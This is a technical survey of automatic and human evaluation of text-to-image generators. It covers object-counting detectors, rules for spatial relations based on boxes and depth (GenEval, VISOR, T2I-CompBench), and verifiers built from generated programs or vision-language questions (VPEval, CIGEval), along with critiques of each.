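| 76–100 | 0.33 | about 0.40 |

There are no separate figures for 51 to 75 objects. The researchers consider the automatic scores supported up to 50 objects and treat higher counts as a stress test. Even below 50, the table is weaker support than it may seem, because a detector that always found exactly half of the objects would still correlate perfectly with the human counts. The lowest range also combines requests for two objects with requests for 25, and reliability may vary a lot within it.

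The choice of detector also affects the score. Using any one of the three detectors instead of all three changed the overall cw-NPS by at least 0.10. That is larger than the 0.07 gap between CountGen and Bounded Attention, the two best methods on single-category prompts for up to 25 objects, and the gap of less than 0.01 between the open generators SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev]. Rankings might stay the same if every generator were scored with the same detector, but comparing scores from different detectors would be meaningless when the differences are this small.

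It is hard to tell whether the low scores for requests above 50 objects are due to the generator or the detector. If every error were an undercount, a single-category score would be the soft count divided by the number requested. CountGen's 0.13 would then mean a soft count of about 11 where the prompt asked for roughly 88 objects. The images could contain 11 objects, or 40 small ones that the detectors mostly missed.

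Yue and Vance tested for such misses more directly by comparing human counts with those of SAM 3, a recent model that outlines every instance of a named object, on images with up to 30 requested objects. On images from the generator FLUX.2 [klein], SAM 3 matched the human count 56% of the time and was on average 3.2 objects too low. On Qwen-Image's images, the figures were 55% and 2.5. Grounding DINO, one of NumBench's three detectors, found fewer objects in FLUX.2 [klein]'s images when the prompt asked for 25 than when it asked for 12, although the median human count rose from 12 to 20.

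Crowding can make detectors miscount even in clean images. Yue and Vance also made composites by arranging a known number of cut-out objects in a grid. On a set limited to objects SAM 3 can recognise, Grounding DINO gave the exact count for 85% of the composites with 12 objects but only 40% of those with 30. SAM 3's accuracy fell from 90% to 83%.

Some of the difficulty comes from objects merging in the generated images. In a simple model by Wadhwa and colleagues, an image has room for M distinguishable objects and the generator places n objects independently and at random. Two objects that land in the same place look like one, so the expected number lost is roughly n(n − 1)/(2M) when n is much smaller than M. With room for 100 objects, the expected loss is 0.06 for a request of four and 0.45 for a request of ten, so it grows much faster than the request. The model fits their finding that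 prompts asking for a grid scored higher (0.45) than those asking for a random arrangement (0.32). It is less useful for diagnosing a single image, because a detector may count a merged pair of apples as one where a person would count two.

NumBench also includes prompts designed to make objects hard to count. Half the prompts include two or three terms from a list that contains "blurry", "merged", "overlapping" and "cropped". A generator that follows the word "merged" may produce an image with no clear count, and then lose points on the count. This probably lowers absolute scores, although it affects every generator.

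### How often people disagree

Human counts can be unreliable because two people often count different numbers of objects in the same image. In the study by Yue and Vance, people clicked on every object they counted, without seeing the prompt. Two people counted each image separately, and a third counted it if they disagreed. Across eight rounds, the first two counts matched for 50% to 82% of the images. In the first three rounds combined, they matched for 74% of images when the prompt asked for two to eight objects and 52% when it asked for 12 to 30.

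Careless counting explains little of the disagreement between people's counts. The researchers mixed in composite images with known numbers of objects, and people counted these exactly right in 83–100% of cases. Agreement also depends heavily on the generator. For the same 16 types of object, the first two counts of each picture matched for 82% of Qwen-Image's pictures but only 33% of SDXL's, so SDXL's pictures are much harder to count. An automatic verifier that disagrees with people more often about SDXL's pictures may not be making mistakes.

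The disagreements are usually small. When new people recounted 48 of the crowded images, the final count stayed the same for 65% of them, and the average difference was about 13%. People can therefore reliably tell an image with 12 objects from one with 20, but their counts are a poor basis for exact match, which requires deciding whether an image has exactly 20.

When people count small numbers of objects in images, most of their disagreements are about whether an image is countable. Li and colleagues compared two annotators on 280 images whose prompts specified two to six objects or parts. When both annotators considered an image countable, their counts matched 98.39% of the time.

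### Benchmarks that use human counts

T2ICountBench and GeckoNum avoid automatic counting. Guo and colleagues had five graduate students judge every image in T2ICountBench, arguing that object detectors and question-answering models "may introduce biases". They tested 15 generators, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, on requests for one to 15 objects. Accuracy was roughly 60–80% for up to five objects and below 10% for nearly all the generators for 11 or more, even though only one of four images had to be correct.

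Kajić and colleagues say human counts are often the gold standard for evaluating generators, but are laborious and expensive. Five people counted the objects in each GeckoNum image, and the most frequent answer became the image's label. They could also enter a range such as "1–2" or a fraction such as 2.5, which a single whole number can't represent.

Neither paper measured how well a detector would perform. Guo and colleagues give no figures for the biases they mention. The five automatic metrics that Kajić and colleagues tested were CLIPScore, three question-answering methods and a model trained to judge whether an image matches a text. Two of these, Gecko and VNLI, could separate correct from incorrect images for all five generators and rank most pairs of generators correctly. The evidence against using detectors on crowded images comes mainly from the later comparisons by Yue and Vance.

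GeckoNum's annotators didn't see the prompt, so they couldn't adjust a doubtful count to match it. The students who judged T2ICountBench had to know the requested number to mark an image as correct or incorrect. Agreement among the students was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58. For GeckoNum, at least three of the five annotators gave the same answer in over 96% of cases. This measure is lenient, because if three annotators count four objects and the other two count three and five, the case is included even though only three of the ten pairs of annotators agree.

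The main argument for detectors is that they cost less than human counters. Yue and Vance paid $0.10 for each human count. NumBench's four locally run systems produced 10.24 million images, so two human counts per image would have cost about $2 million at that price. Yue and Vance used human counts to compare different generators. For most experiments within a single generator, they used SAM 3 and checked it against human counts of a smaller set of images.

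## How are spatial relations checked from boxes?

The simplest check compares the centres of two boxes. Image coordinates start at the top left corner, so x grows to the right and y grows downwards. If object B's centre has the larger x, B is to the right of object A, and if it has the larger y, B is below A. Under this rule, every pair of objects has both a horizontal and a vertical relation unless their centres have exactly the same x or y.

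That is too strict for generated images, where objects often overlap or merge. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that annotators saw no offset between such objects, while the plain rule still placed one to the left of the other. They therefore added a margin that grows with the size of the boxes. With w and h for a box's width and height,

- B is right of A if x_B > x_A + c(w_A + w_B)
- B is left of A if x_B < x_A − c(w_A + w_B)
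- B is below A if y_B > y_A + c(h_A + h_B)
- B is above A if y_B < y_A − c(h_A + h_B)

The GenEval paper prints the last inequality backwards. As printed, it would classify B as above A in almost every case except those where B is actually above A.

The researchers chose c = 0.1 because it gave the best agreement with the annotators. Suppose A's box is 200 by 200 pixels, centred at (300, 400), and B's is 200 by 300 pixels, centred at (350, 380).

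| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| B's centre minus A's | 50 | −20 |
| Margin | 0.1 × (200 + 200) = 40 | 0.1 × (200 + 300) = 50 |
| Verdict | B is right of A | neither above nor below |

The plain rule would also have put B above A. GenEval's margin is still lenient. Two boxes that just touch side by side have centres half their combined width apart, and GenEval requires only a fifth of that distance. In the example, B counts as being to the right of A even though three quarters of B's width overlaps with A's.

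GenEval's high agreement with people on the position task is weaker evidence for the margin rule than it seems. GenEval passed only 3% to 13% of the position images from the three sources in the human study, and many of the rest probably failed because an object was missing. Stable Diffusion v2.1 failed on about half of its images in the two-object task, which doesn't check position. The annotators were also told to judge left and right from the viewer's perspective, so the study couldn't show whether people would naturally read a prompt that way.

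*SpatialBench-UC* (2026) uses a verifier that returns "undecidable" if an object is missing, if several detections could be the same object, if the boxes overlap heavily in a left-right prompt, or if the centres are too close to the margin. This avoids verdicts based on a few pixels, but a pass rate over the remaining images means little without the share marked undecidable.

### VISOR and its conditional version

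Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022) introduced VISOR, a score that uses the plain centre rule, in *Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They wrote eight prompts for every pair of COCO's 80 object classes, covering four relations and both orders of the objects. This gave 25,280 prompts, such as "An elephant to the right of a cat", with four images per prompt. They detected the objects with OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary model, at a low confidence threshold of 0.1.

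An image counts towards VISOR if the detector finds both objects and their centres are in the requested relation. Conditional VISOR leaves out the images in which an object is missing:

VISOR = P(both objects found and relation correct)

VISOR_cond = P(relation correct | both objects found)

In the paper's small example of 16 images, five are correct, six show both objects in the wrong arrangement and five lack an object. VISOR is 5/16, or 31%. Conditional VISOR counts only the 11 images with both objects, so it is 5/11, or 45%. VISOR always equals the conditional score multiplied by the share of images with both objects.

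| Generator | Both objects found | VISOR | Conditional VISOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 63.9% | 37.9% | 59.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47.8% | 30.3% | 63.2% |
| CogView2 | 18.5% | 12.2% | 65.9% |
| GLIDE | 3.4% | 2.0% | 59.1% |

DALL-E 2 had the highest VISOR of the ten generators and methods tested, and CogView2 had the highest conditional score. VISOR is the better measure for someone who wants a usable picture, because a picture missing one of the requested objects is useless to them even if the other is in the right place. The conditional score is more useful to a researcher studying whether a generator responds to words like "left". *Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset* (2024) uses it as the main measure, arguing that it separates spatial understanding from the ability to produce the objects.

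The conditional score does not fully separate the ability to arrange objects from the ability to produce them, because it covers a different set of images for each generator. For CogView2, it covers fewer than a fifth of the images. Gokhale and colleagues found that generators were better at both producing and arranging two objects that often appear together in real photographs. CogView2's scored images may therefore include a larger share of these easier pairs than DALL-E 2's.

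A generator that ignored the relation entirely would still get a conditional score of about 50%, because an image with both objects satisfies either "left" or "right" (ignoring exact ties) and the prompts ask for each equally often. All ten scores were between 59% and 66%, so the best was only 16 percentage points above chance.

Reversing the relation in a prompt changes a score computed from boxes but hardly changes CLIPScore. When the researchers swapped each relation for its opposite and scored the same images again, the average CLIPScore changed by less than 0.002 for every generator. DALL-E 2's VISOR score would fall from 0.38 to 0.26, because the images that pass the reversed prompts are those that showed both objects in the wrong arrangement for the original prompts. The paper's table gives a drop of 0.55, which is impossible for a score that starts at 0.38.

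In a human study of 1,000 images from each of four generators, people and VISOR ranked the generators in the same order. In 20% to 27% of individual images, however, the detector and the annotators disagreed about whether both objects were present. Where the conditional score applied, they disagreed about the relation in roughly a quarter of cases. Ambiguous images probably account for some of this disagreement. All three annotators agreed on the spatial relation for only 23% to 48% of images, depending on the generator, and they judged the two objects to be merged in 32% of DALL-E 2's images. If a cow's markings appear on a donut, neither object is clearly on the left, but the plain centre rule still assigns them a left-right order.

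### Distance and overlap in T2I-CompBench

T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for compositional prompts, adds conditions on direction and overlap. Huang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *T2I-CompBench++*, describe the rules for both the original and their expanded version. The detector is UniDet, which its developers trained on four datasets, including COCO. The first object is left of the second if three conditions hold:

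1. x₁ < x₂
2. |x₁ − x₂| > |y₁ − y₂|
3. IoU < 0.1

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The rules for right, top and bottom are similar.

The boxes in the GenEval example pass under GenEval's rule but fail under this one. The horizontal distance is larger than the vertical one, as required, but the boxes share 30,000 of the 70,000 pixels they cover together, so their IoU of 0.43 is too high.

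The two benchmarks also treat diagonals differently. If B is 150 pixels to the right of A and 200 pixels higher, GenEval accepts both "right of" and "above", while T2I-CompBench accepts only "on the top of". People might reasonably use either description, so a low score can reflect the benchmark's definition of "right" as much as the generator's mistakes.

T2I-CompBench also has three vaguer relations, "next to", "near" and "on the side of", which it checks by comparing the distance between the centres with a threshold. This distance depends on the size of the objects. Two parked trucks can touch while their centres are far apart, and two coins can have close centres despite a wide gap between them. Measuring the gap between the edges would avoid this problem.

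According to *InfSplign* (2025), which describes a method for improving spatial accuracy, the benchmark's published score is a weighted combination of the position result and the confidence of both detections, rather than simply the share of images that meet the conditions. An image with two clearly recognisable objects in the wrong places could therefore receive some credit, and a correct image could lose points because the detection confidence for one object was low.

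Huang and colleagues compared the score with human ratings and found a Kendall's τ of 0.48 for two-dimensional relations, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4V, a vision-language model, and 0.27 for CLIPScore. The detector was the best automatic judge they tested, but it was far from a substitute for people. The result also depended on a threshold they had chosen with the help of human ratings, and τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.48 across the four values they tried. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) argues that scores based on box centres in general are often inaccurate in complex scenes.

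### In front, behind and bigger

Two boxes don't show which object is nearer to the camera. T2I-CompBench++ therefore adds a depth estimator, a network that predicts the relative distance of every pixel from a single image. In the version it uses, larger values mean nearer. With d₁ and d₂ for the average depth values of the two objects, the first is in front of the second if

d₁ > d₂ and IoU > 0.5

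The rules for "behind" and "hidden by" are similar.

The overlap condition is very strict. The IoU of two boxes is highest when one lies completely inside the other, and it then equals the smaller area divided by the larger. Any pair in which one box has less than half the area of the other therefore fails. One of the benchmark's prompts is "a cat in front of a chair". Suppose the cat's box is 150 by 120 pixels and lies entirely within the chair's, which is 200 by 300. The IoU is 18,000/60,000, or 0.3, so the image fails however accurate the depth estimate is. If the cat were slightly to one side, so that its box extended past the chair's, the IoU would be even lower.

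When a pair does overlap enough, most of the pixels in each box also belong to the other box. If the score averages depth over whole boxes, the two averages come largely from the same part of the image, so the difference between them may be small. Masks would help, because the verifier could average over only the pixels of each object.

A verifier can compare the sizes of two objects by comparing the areas of their boxes, w_A × h_A and w_B × h_B. VPEval, the evaluation framework in the visual programming paper by Cho, Zala and Bansal, has a module for such comparisons. Box area measures an object's size in the picture, which depends on its distance from the camera. At twice the distance, an object appears half as wide and half as tall, so its box has a quarter of the area. A dog close to the camera can therefore have a larger box than a horse at the back of a field, and the verifier would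 wrongly classify the dog as the larger animal.

Thin objects can also cause errors in this check. A fishing rod held diagonally has a large box that is almost entirely background. Using the mask's area instead would solve this, but comparing the dog and the horse would still require a correction for distance.

### Evidence against the depth-based score

Khan, Chen and Schmid (2025) present *ComposeAnything*, a method that plans an image's layout before generating it. They rejected the depth-based score as "inaccurate and overly punitive", citing a comparison in T2I-CompBench++ between Stable Diffusion v2 and Attend-and-Excite, a technique that modifies how Stable Diffusion generates images. With the technique, human ratings rose by 3.6 points out of 100, while the depth-based score fell by 0.08 points. The original scale runs from 0 to 1.

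The table gives the results for all six generators and methods in that comparison, converted to points out of 100.

| | Human rating | Depth-based score | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GORS | 55.47 | 35.72 | 31.40 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 54.00 | 32.22 | 30.96 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 50.40 | 32.30 | 31.00 |
| Structured Diffusion | 50.27 | 32.24 | 30.93 |
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | 49.87 | 30.30 | 30.01 |
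| Composable Diffusion | 49.33 | 28.47 | 29.55 |

The example is one of only two pairs out of 15 that the depth-based score and people rank in opposite orders. The human ratings are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest. For each generator, three workers rated 50 images on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided the ratings by five. A rise of 3.6 points is therefore 0.18 on the workers' scale, which could easily be chance with so few images.

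The table isn't good evidence for the depth-based score either, because CLIPScore puts only one pair in the wrong order even though it doesn't check which object is in front. Huang and colleagues found that the depth-based score correlated better with human ratings than CLIPScore did, but its Kendall's τ was only 0.31, compared with 0.22 for CLIPScore.

Khan and colleagues blame outdated detection and depth models, but the overlap condition is a better reason to distrust the check. It rejects correct images by design, and newer models would not remove it.

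ComposeAnything replaced the T2I-CompBench++ score with one from GPT-4.1, a vision-language model that first looks for the required objects and then judges the relation. An image gets 0 points if an object is missing or the relation is wrong, 1 if the relation is ambiguous and 2 if everything is correct. The change can affect rankings. T2I-CompBench++ had Stable Diffusion 3 slightly ahead of FLUX.1 on depth relations, at 40.8 against 38.7. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, FLUX was ahead by 59.5 to 49.4, although the two papers may have used different versions of the generators. ComposeAnything's own method scored 77.2, but GPT-4.1 had also planned its layouts, so the same misreading of a prompt could affect both the image and its score.

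### What boxes cannot express

A perfect detector would eliminate some of these errors by finding every visible object, separating overlapping objects, and drawing tight boxes. Other errors would remain, because two scenes can have identical boxes even if only one matches the prompt.

| Prompt | Two scenes that can have the same boxes | What the verifier would also need |
|---|---|---|
| A suitcase under a table | The suitcase is between the table's legs, or in front of the table | The positions of both in three dimensions |
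| A lamp above a table, seen from overhead | The lamp hangs from the ceiling, or stands on the table | The camera's direction and the lamp's height |
| A dog on a woman's left | The woman faces the camera, or has her back to it | The direction she is facing |
| A dog chasing a cat | The dog runs after the cat, or both run from something else | Poses and direction of movement |
| A man holding an umbrella | The umbrella is in his hand, or leans against a wall behind him | Contact between the hand and the handle |

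Suppose the suitcase is under the table. The table's box, which includes the legs, is 600 pixels wide and 400 high. The suitcase's box is 200 by 180, and its centre is 110 pixels directly below the table's. If "under" means the same as "below", GenEval's rule requires a distance of more than 0.1 × (400 + 180), or 58 pixels, so the image passes. An image with the suitcase in front of the table would also pass if the boxes were the same. T2I-CompBench would fail both images, because the suitcase's box lies inside the table's and the IoU is 0.15, above the limit of 0.1. If the suitcase's box were less than two thirds as large in area, the IoU would fall below the limit and both images would pass. A depth estimate could help to tell the two scenes apart, but the verifier would need a rule for "under" that uses it.

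Comparing box centres works for ordinary photographs because the camera is usually upright and roughly level. With an unusual camera angle, "above" in the picture may not match "above" in the scene. Seen from directly overhead, a hanging lamp and the table below it have nearly the same centre, so a correct image fails the check. A cup on the floor beyond the table appears higher in the picture, so it wrongly passes as "above" the table.

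The rule gives the wrong answer for the woman's left whenever she faces the camera, because her left is then on the viewer's right. *GenSpace* (2025), a benchmark for spatial prompts, tests egocentric relations, which depend on the viewer's position, separately from allocentric ones, which don't. It also has separate categories for camera pose and object pose. A verifier could estimate which way the woman faces and reverse the rule when necessary, but it would first have to determine from the prompt whether "left" means her left or the viewer's.

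Boxes record only where objects are, so they don't capture actions such as "chasing" and "holding". Huang and colleagues classify "hold" and similar verbs as non-spatial and don't use the detector for them. On these prompts, GPT-4V had the highest correlation with human ratings, with a Kendall's τ of 0.48 compared with 0.25 for CLIPScore. Khan and colleagues faced the same limit when planning images. They instruct GPT-4.1 to treat a man throwing a basketball as a single object, because separate boxes can't easily put the ball in his hands.

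### Asking questions instead

*Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead of boxes. Its benchmark, SpatialGenEval, has 1,230 prompts of about 60 words each. Every prompt combines ten aspects of a scene, including position, orientation, relative size, occlusion, motion, and cause and effect. Google's multimodal model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts and one question for each aspect, and people checked and corrected them.

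The verifier is another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It receives the image and the questions but not the prompt, so it can't copy the answers from the prompt. For the suitcase, a question in this style would be where the suitcase is relative to the table, with "under it" and "in front of it" among the choices. Each question has four possible answers plus "None", for images that match none of the four. Human reviewers also removed questions that gave away their own answers.

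This format can cover every row of the table above, because the test can include anything that can be put into a question, such as whether an object is on the woman's own left or what the dog is doing. But the accuracy of the answers depends on how well the model recognizes the relation. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4V was less reliable than the detector on left, right, above and below. GPT-4V was an early model of its kind, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. The comparison also covered simple directions, which are the relations boxes handle best.

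Wang and colleagues ask the model each question five times and count the image as correct on that aspect only if the model chooses the right answer at least four times. Random guessing among five options would pass less than 1% of the time. The rule can also reject correct images. If the model has an independent 80% chance of choosing the right answer each time, a correct image passes only 74% of the time. Repetition doesn't correct consistent errors, so a model that always confuses a person's left with the viewer's would give the same wrong answer all five times.

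## How does a generated program evaluate an image?

The checks described so far work on prompts of a known type, such as those built from GenEval's templates, which supply a record of what each image needs. A free-form prompt such as "three apples in front of a blue bowl" has no such record, so the checks have to be chosen for that prompt. In visual programming, a language model chooses them by writing a short program that calls vision tools. Running the program on the image produces the answer.

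### VisProg and ViperGPT

Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, introduced the approach with VisProg, a system that answers questions about images and edits them. They gave GPT-3, a language model that can't process images, a set of instructions with a hand-written program for each, and GPT-3 wrote programs for new instructions in the same style. One of the hand-written examples answers the question "Is the vehicle in the top of the image?" in four steps:

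1. Crop the image to its top part.
2. Run a detector on the crop to find vehicles.
3. Count the boxes.
4. Return "yes" if the count is above zero and "no" otherwise.

An interpreter runs the program's lines in order and stores each result under a name so that later lines can use it. On a sample of GQA, a set of multi-step questions about photographs, VisProg answered 50.5% of the questions correctly when it took a vote over five runs. ViLT, the question-answering model that VisProg calls for simple questions, scored 47.8% on its own. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 cases by hand and found that the most common cause of error was a wrong program, which affected 16% of the cases.

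*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) used Codex, a language model for writing code, to write ordinary Python programs. Codex received a description of the available vision functions, with examples, but not their code. To work out how many muffins each child in a picture can have for it to be fair, the program uses a vision model to find eight muffins and two children, then divides eight by two in Python. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, against 44.7% for BLIP-2, the model its programs call to answer simple questions about an image.

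Because the answer comes from running the code, anyone can trace it back through the intermediate values, but those values can still be wrong. If the detector had found only seven muffins, the same program would have rounded down and returned three.

### The eight modules of VPEval

VPEval, by Cho and colleagues, applies visual programming to generated images. Three of its eight modules run vision models, and the other five apply rules to what those models return.

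| Module | What it does | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| objDet | finds objects that match a phrase and returns their boxes and depth | Grounding DINO for boxes, DPT for depth |
| ocr | reads the text in an image | EasyOCR |
| vqa | answers a multiple-choice question | BLIP-2 |
| objectEval | checks that an object is present | objDet |
| countEval | compares a count with a condition such as "==3" or "<5" | objDet |
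| spatialEval | checks a relation between two objects | objDet for left, right, above, below, front and behind; vqa for the rest |
| scaleEval | compares the sizes of two objects | objDet for smaller, bigger and same; vqa for the rest |
| textEval | checks that a given text appears | ocr |

There is no module for colour. Colours, poses and actions all go to BLIP-2 as questions.

VPEval has two kinds of program. For five single skills (object, count, spatial relation, scale and text rendering), Cho and colleagues wrote the programs by hand, and each consists of one call. The 3,803 skill prompts come from templates filled with COCO's 80 classes, counts from one to four, and 31 words for the text prompts. This half works much like GenEval.

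For free-form prompts, GPT-3.5 writes the program. It receives the list of modules, 12 example prompts with their programs, and a new prompt. It then chooses which parts of the new prompt to check and which module should check each one. Generating a program costs less than a cent. Cho and colleagues published their generated programs, which saves others the cost and keeps scores comparable, since running GPT-3.5 again could produce different checks.

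The score for a free-form prompt is the average of the module outputs. With m_i for the output of the i-th of n calls, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail,

score = (1/n) Σ_i m_i

### A program for three apples

A program for "three apples in front of a blue bowl" could look like this:

```
objectEval(image, "apple")
objectEval(image, "bowl")
countEval(image, "apple", "==3")
vqa(image, "what color is the bowl?", "blue, red, green, white", "blue")
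spatialEval(image, "bowl", "apple", "front")
```

The last argument of the vqa call is the expected answer. The relation in spatialEval applies to the second object, so the last line checks that the apples are in front of the bowl. Suppose the image shows four apples in front of a blue bowl, and every module works correctly.

| Check | Module output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apple present | four boxes | 1 |
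| Bowl present | one box | 1 |
| Exactly three apples | found four | 0 |
| Bowl is blue | "blue" | 1 |
| Apples in front of the bowl | apples nearer than the bowl | 1 |
| Average | | 0.8 |

VPEval also draws the boxes and adds a line of text for each result, so a user can see that the count lowered the score. But 0.8 looks like a good score for an image that is wrong. GenEval gives no partial credit, so it would have scored the image zero.

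Averaging can also rank generators in the wrong order. Suppose one generator always draws a fourth apple and gets everything else right, while another produces a perfect image three times out of four and an empty table the fourth time. The generator that never produces a correct image averages 0.8, and the other averages 0.75. The score also depends on how the program divides up the prompt. Both objectEval calls are redundant, because an image with exactly three apples contains an apple, and spatialEval can't succeed without a bowl. Without those calls, the four-apple image's score would drop from 0.8 to 0.67.

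Another weakness is that four of the five calls in this program depend on the same detector, since only the colour question goes to BLIP-2. If the apples in a correct image hide much of the bowl, the detector may miss it. The presence check for the bowl then fails, and so does the spatial check, which needs the bowl's box. The correct image gets 0.6, less than the image with four apples. If the detector misses the apples instead, three checks fail and the score is 0.4. The explanations would then list three faults in a correct image because the detector made a single kind of mistake.

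### How well VPEval agreed with people

Cho and colleagues tested the skill programs on 500 images, 20 from each of five generators for each of the five skills. Two expert annotators judged every image as correct or incorrect, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human judgments, multiplied by 100. The mixed version of VPEval uses BLIP-2 in place of the detector and depth estimator for presence, spatial relations and scale.

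| Skill | CLIP similarity | BLIP-2 questions | VPEval | Mixed VPEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 35.2 | 63.7 | 34.5 | 63.7 |
| Count | 38.6 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Spatial | 35.4 | 38.9 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| Scale | 13.7 | 26.1 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| Text rendering | 40.0 | 31.3 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Overall | 20.4 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

(The paper's main text gives 66.6 as VPEval's overall correlation, which doesn't match its table.)

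The difference was by far the largest for reading text, because BLIP-2 was poor at it and VPEval used a dedicated text reader. On counting, which ought to be the detector's strength, VPEval was less than one point ahead of BLIP-2, which is too small to count as a difference with 100 images per skill. These prompts asked for only one to four objects, so the result doesn't show how the two would compare on crowded images. On object presence, the simplest check, the detector did much worse than BLIP-2 and slightly worse than CLIP.

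The object and text correlations are less reliable than they look, because nearly all the images in each of these skills had the same outcome. On the full set of skill prompts, VPEval passed an average of 93% of the five generators' object images and 5% of their text images. At those rates, 100 object images would include about seven failures and 100 text images about five successes, so a few verdicts could change either correlation substantially. The overall correlations are higher than most of the skill correlations, probably because they pool skills with very different pass rates. A verifier that passed every object image and failed every text image without looking at any of them would still correlate with human judgments overall.

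The comparison is fair to BLIP-2 in one important way, because BLIP-2 also had the prompt broken into parts for spatial relations and scale. Cho and colleagues asked it three separate questions (is the first object there, is the second there, is the relation right) and required "yes" to all three. VPEval's ten-point lead on spatial relations therefore probably comes from its use of boxes and depth. Even there, the mixed version did slightly better than VPEval.

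The test on free-form prompts used 800 existing images, made by five generators from 160 prompts, which people had rated from 1 to 5. VPEval's scores had a correlation of 56.9 with these ratings, and the mixed version of VPEval reached 60.3. TIFA, in which a language model writes questions and a vision-language model answers them, reached 55.9, and CLIP reached 33.2. VPEval's one-point lead over TIFA is very weak evidence that a program with detectors evaluates images better than a list of questions.

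The prompts may explain why the lead was so small. Cho and colleagues labelled the 81 elements in 20 of them and found that 11 concerned layout, while the rest were objects and attributes. The prompts therefore rarely test layout, where a detector's boxes are most useful, and BLIP-2 evaluates the attributes in any case.

Two experts also checked the generated programs for 50 of the prompts. The programs covered 94% of the elements in the prompts, and the modules were right 83% of the time in a random sample of three per program. GPT-3.5 was therefore less of a problem than the vision models it called, whereas wrong programs were the largest source of error for VisProg on GQA. A VPEval program is easier to write because it is mostly a list of separate checks, and no line needs the result of an earlier one. But if a program had five modules and their errors were independent, all five would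 be right for only 39% of images. The real figure could be higher, because modules that share a detector tend to be wrong together.

### The criticism of Ross and colleagues

A correlation with human ratings doesn't show why a verifier accepts an image. In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in VPEval, TIFA, CLIPScore and DSG, another question-answering method. They used captions from COCO, which gave 11,525 images per generator, and from Winoground, a harder set, which gave 769. They generated the questions and programs with Llama 2 70B instead of GPT-3.5, so some of the flaws they found may be specific to Llama 2.

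Their most damaging finding is that the expected answers to the questions VPEval sends to its vqa module are highly predictable. On COCO, 61.5% were yes/no questions, and "yes" was the correct answer to 99.2% of them. The rest were multiple-choice, and the first option was correct in 93.8% of them. Models like BLIP-2 are known to favour "yes" and the first option. By these figures, code that always answered "yes" to the yes/no questions and chose the first option for the rest would get about 97% right without an image.

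Ross and colleagues then tried something close to this by replacing the vision-language model with Flan-T5-XL, a language model that received the questions and answer options but no image. Scores fell only slightly. When they kept the vision-language model but swapped in random images, scores fell sharply for every metric. Scrambling the words of the questions or using CLIP to choose the answers also lowered scores.

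The random-image test shows that the model did use the image, since a model that said "yes" out of habit would have given the same scores as before. Flan-T5-XL scores well for a less worrying reason, which is that agreeing with the prompt is nearly always the expected answer. But it would give every image for a prompt the same score, so it could never show that one generator is better than another. VPEval can distinguish between generators, and on COCO captions it gave the weakest 59.6 and the strongest 79.1. However, a VPEval score of 80 is less impressive than it looks, because a model with no access to the image can score nearly as high. Real photographs scored 77.3 with their own captions, less than the best generator's images, which is another sign that the level of the score means little. Ross and colleagues suggest that real photographs may simply be more crowded and detailed.

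Two of their other arguments are weaker. They found that scores fall as the number of generated questions rises, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.97 on COCO, and suggest that the language model's part of the process might be enough to infer the score. But the number of questions depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every generator and can't explain the 20-point difference between them. The correlations also seem to come from averages over groups of prompts, because the paper treats a correlation of −0.44 on Winoground as not significant, when it would be significant over 769 separate images. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual images, which makes a correlation look much stronger.

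They also found almost no correlation between the scores and three "visual properties": how easily the prompt's words bring an image to mind, how concrete the words are, and how many of them name classes in ImageNet, a large image dataset. They took this as a sign that the metrics don't use the image enough. But all three properties describe the prompt, so even a metric that judged every image perfectly could be unrelated to them.

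VPEval's human study partly addresses the concern about yes-bias. On object presence, BLIP-2's answers had a correlation of 63.7 with human judgments, while a model that always answered "yes" would have had none. The bias is also limited to the vqa module, because countEval and textEval compare a number or a string with the one in the prompt. For the vqa module, Ross and colleagues propose including some questions whose correct answer is "no". A program for the apple prompt could include a question about whether the bowl is red as well as one about whether it is blue, and a model that always answered "yes" would get one of them wrong.

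### Verifiers that call tools in 2025 and 2026

GPT-3.5 wrote VPEval's programs without access to the image, so it couldn't examine the image more closely when a result was unclear. *A Unified Agentic Framework for Evaluating Conditional Image Generation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CIGEval, which uses GPT-4o, a model that can process the image itself. CIGEval splits the evaluation into questions, and GPT-4o picks a tool for each. One tool finds an object with Grounding DINO, and another darkens everything outside a chosen region. A third locates the differences between two images, and a fourth lists the objects, attributes and relations in a single image.

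CIGEval scores each question from 0 to 10 and takes the lowest score as the result. A correct bowl could no longer offset the wrong count in an image with four apples, but a single mistaken zero would also give a correct image a score of zero. On 4,801 images from seven tasks, its average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.4625, compared with 0.47 between human raters. The gains over earlier metrics were largest in tasks with several conditions, such as placing two given subjects in one picture. Only one of the seven tasks was generating an image from text alone, so the average is limited evidence of how well CIGEval checks images against prompts.

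*RAISE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to improve images rather than to rank generators. It generates several candidates, checks the best one against a list of requirements, and uses the failures to rewrite the prompt or edit the image in the next round. RAISE runs the same tools on every image it checks instead of letting the model choose them. Florence-2 and Grounded SAM 2 provide a caption and boxes, and MiDaS estimates depth. A vision-language model then uses the image and the tool results, given as text, to answer a yes/no question for each requirement.

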